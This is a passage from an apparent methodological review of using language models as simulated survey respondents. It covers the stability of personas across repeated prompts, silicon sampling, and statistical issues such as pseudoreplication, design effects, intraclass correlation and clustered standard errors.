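All these studies changed the training, the prompt or the conversation to get a different persona. *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, which found that preferences over countries depend on the setting, also varied the context. None of them shows that 100 fresh conversations with an identical prompt contain several personas.

*Stable Personas* (2026) comes closer because it repeated conversations under identical conditions. Models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms or received no persona instruction. The study scored them using their own questionnaire answers and observers' ratings. Differences between conversations under the same conditions accounted for only 6.8 percent of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 7.2 percent in the observers' ratings.

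These percentages are low partly because the prompted personas were so different. Suppose two equally common personas average 10 and 30 points, and each one's score has a standard deviation of 3 across conversations. The variance between personas is 100 and the variance within them is 9, so variation across repeated conversations accounts for about 8 percent of the total. If a researcher used only one of the prompts, it would account for all of the variance. With no assigned persona, the condition most like an ordinary choice experiment, DeepSeek's questionnaire scores were unusually variable, with a standard deviation of 6.28.

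Writing style seems less stable. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) took three samples from each prompted persona and calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from differences between personas rather than between samples of the same persona. Averaged over seven linguistic features, the ICC ranged from 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her to 0.505 for Qwen3-4B, so about half to five sixths of the variance was within personas. The paper attributes this to sampling noise, which is probably right for most of it, but the within-persona variance would also include any unprompted shift in persona between samples.

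A small pilot study suggests that repeating an identical prompt does not produce a varied population of personas. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (2026), ten simulated fans chatted during an online concert. Without persona prompts, all ten wrote messages of similar length, used capitals and emojis at similar rates, and posted about 32 messages, the maximum possible. With persona prompts, they differed clearly. Averages over a whole session could hide brief changes of persona, and chat style is not the same as preference, but a varied population should still have produced some differences between the fans' averages.

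By default, it is therefore better to treat repeated answers to the same prompt as the random output of one model than as answers from a population of personas. For one-token answers, there is hardly an alternative. The question remains open for models that write long reasoning traces, since a trace could establish a persona before the model makes its choice.

### Prompted populations in survey research

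Some researchers use prompts to create a population of personas. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic backgrounds of real American survey respondents and compared its answers with theirs. They called the method silicon sampling, and many others have since used simulated respondents to pilot surveys or replicate experiments.

Simulated respondents are often too much alike. Lin cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which ChatGPT reproduced average political attitudes, but with less variation than among real people. It also reversed some relationships between respondents' characteristics and their attitudes. In another study Lin cites, simulated people failed to show the wisdom of crowds, where the average of many guesses is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. This effect depends on independent errors that cancel out, but the simulated people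 all relied on the same model's knowledge.

A model that reacts more strongly to persona prompts is not necessarily more realistic. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 57 attributes, such as a stated tolerance for risk, changed the log odds between two answers before and after post-training in seven pairs of small open-weight models. In OLMo 3, the first stage of post-training strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. The pattern of changes in one pair of models also predicted the changes in another pair poorly. With only its overall strength adjusted, it predicted them worse than a single multiplier for all attributes did in 40 of 42 cases.

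Zhou and colleagues compared models with human survey answers and found that choosing the more responsive version of a model could make the fit worse. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this disadvantage but did not correct cases where the model put the groups in the wrong order. A simulated population therefore needs to be compared again with human data whenever the model or the wording changes.

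### What 1,000 draws can support

According to Lin's review, treating 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent participants is a statistical error. One model's answers to the same prompt in fresh conversations can be independent draws from its output distribution, but they all come from one network with one training history. If x makes up 50 percent of 1,000 such answers, the standard error of that share is 1.6 percentage points. That figure applies only to that model, prompt and decoding settings.

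Lin's workflow paper distinguishes the single response that a researcher observes from the larger unit that the researcher sampled or manipulated, and from the level at which the conclusion applies. Using many responses from one unit as if each were a separate unit is called pseudoreplication. The right unit depends on the claim:

| Claim about | Unit of analysis | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
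| This model and this exact prompt | One answer from a fresh conversation | More answers |
| This model across wordings of the question | The average for each wording | More wordings |
| This model across many menus or dilemmas | The average for each menu or dilemma | More menus or dilemmas |
| Language models in general | The average for each model | More models |

Several choices from the same conversation belong together as one cluster.

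The cost of clustering depends on how similar the answers within a cluster are. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in 20 models, give the standard formula from survey research:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per cluster and ρ is the ICC. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of fully independent answers that would be equally informative.

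Suppose that ρ is 0.1 for different wordings of a question. If the average share of x is 50 percent, this means that its share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of about 16 points. The value of 1,000 answers then depends on how the researcher distributes them:

| Design | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wordings, 1 answer each | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 wordings, 20 answers each | 2.9 | 345 |
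| 10 wordings, 100 answers each | 10.9 | 92 |
| 1 wording, 1,000 answers | 100.9 | 10 |

Estimating ρ requires at least two wordings, so a researcher who used only one would not know how little information the answers provided. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar calculation by Žatuchin for a generalizability coefficient, which measures how well scores carry over to other test conditions. Increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

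The adjustment is unnecessary if the researcher wants to describe only the wordings in the experiment. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatments, not just on whether answers within a group are correlated. For example, a company that always uses the same prompt can treat that prompt as fixed.

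For a balanced design with one kind of cluster, the researcher can average the answers within each cluster and compute the standard error from those averages. When every wording appears with every menu, Lin recommends a multilevel model with separate random effects for each source of variation, such as session and item. Menus that share a scenario should form a larger cluster. Lin cites Miller's finding that ignoring dependence within clusters can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more.

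When two models answer the same items, the comparison should use the difference on each item. Suppose one model chooses the safer option 60 percent of the time and another 55 percent, averaged over 40 menus. Each model's share varies between menus with a standard deviation of 25 points, but the difference between the models has a standard deviation of only 10. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.6 points, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence that the models differ. Pairing the answers by menu reduces the standard error to 1.6 points, about a third of the gap.

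Claims about models in general are the hardest to support. The watch experiment collected millions of answers but tested only two models, so its results describe only those two. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than five models as essentially descriptive. According to Didenko and colleagues, even with 11 to 20 models, tests at a nominal 5 percent level wrongly reject a true hypothesis 8 to 12 percent of the time, and a common rule of thumb is to have about 50 clusters. Models are also not fully independent of each other. Two of the seven pairs that Zhou and colleagues studied, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1, start from the same base model.

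Persona prompts form clusters in the same way. If a researcher writes 100 persona prompts and collects 10 answers to each, the personas are the unit for a claim about how the model responds to such prompts, but they are still 100 prompts to one network. The number of answers that each persona needs depends on the ICC, because the reliability of an average of n answers is

nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

*The Chameleon's Limit* found an ICC of 0.505 for Qwen3-4B, which means four samples per persona give a reliability of 0.8. Reaching the same reliability with MiniMax-M2-Her, whose ICC was 0.166, takes about 20 samples per persona.
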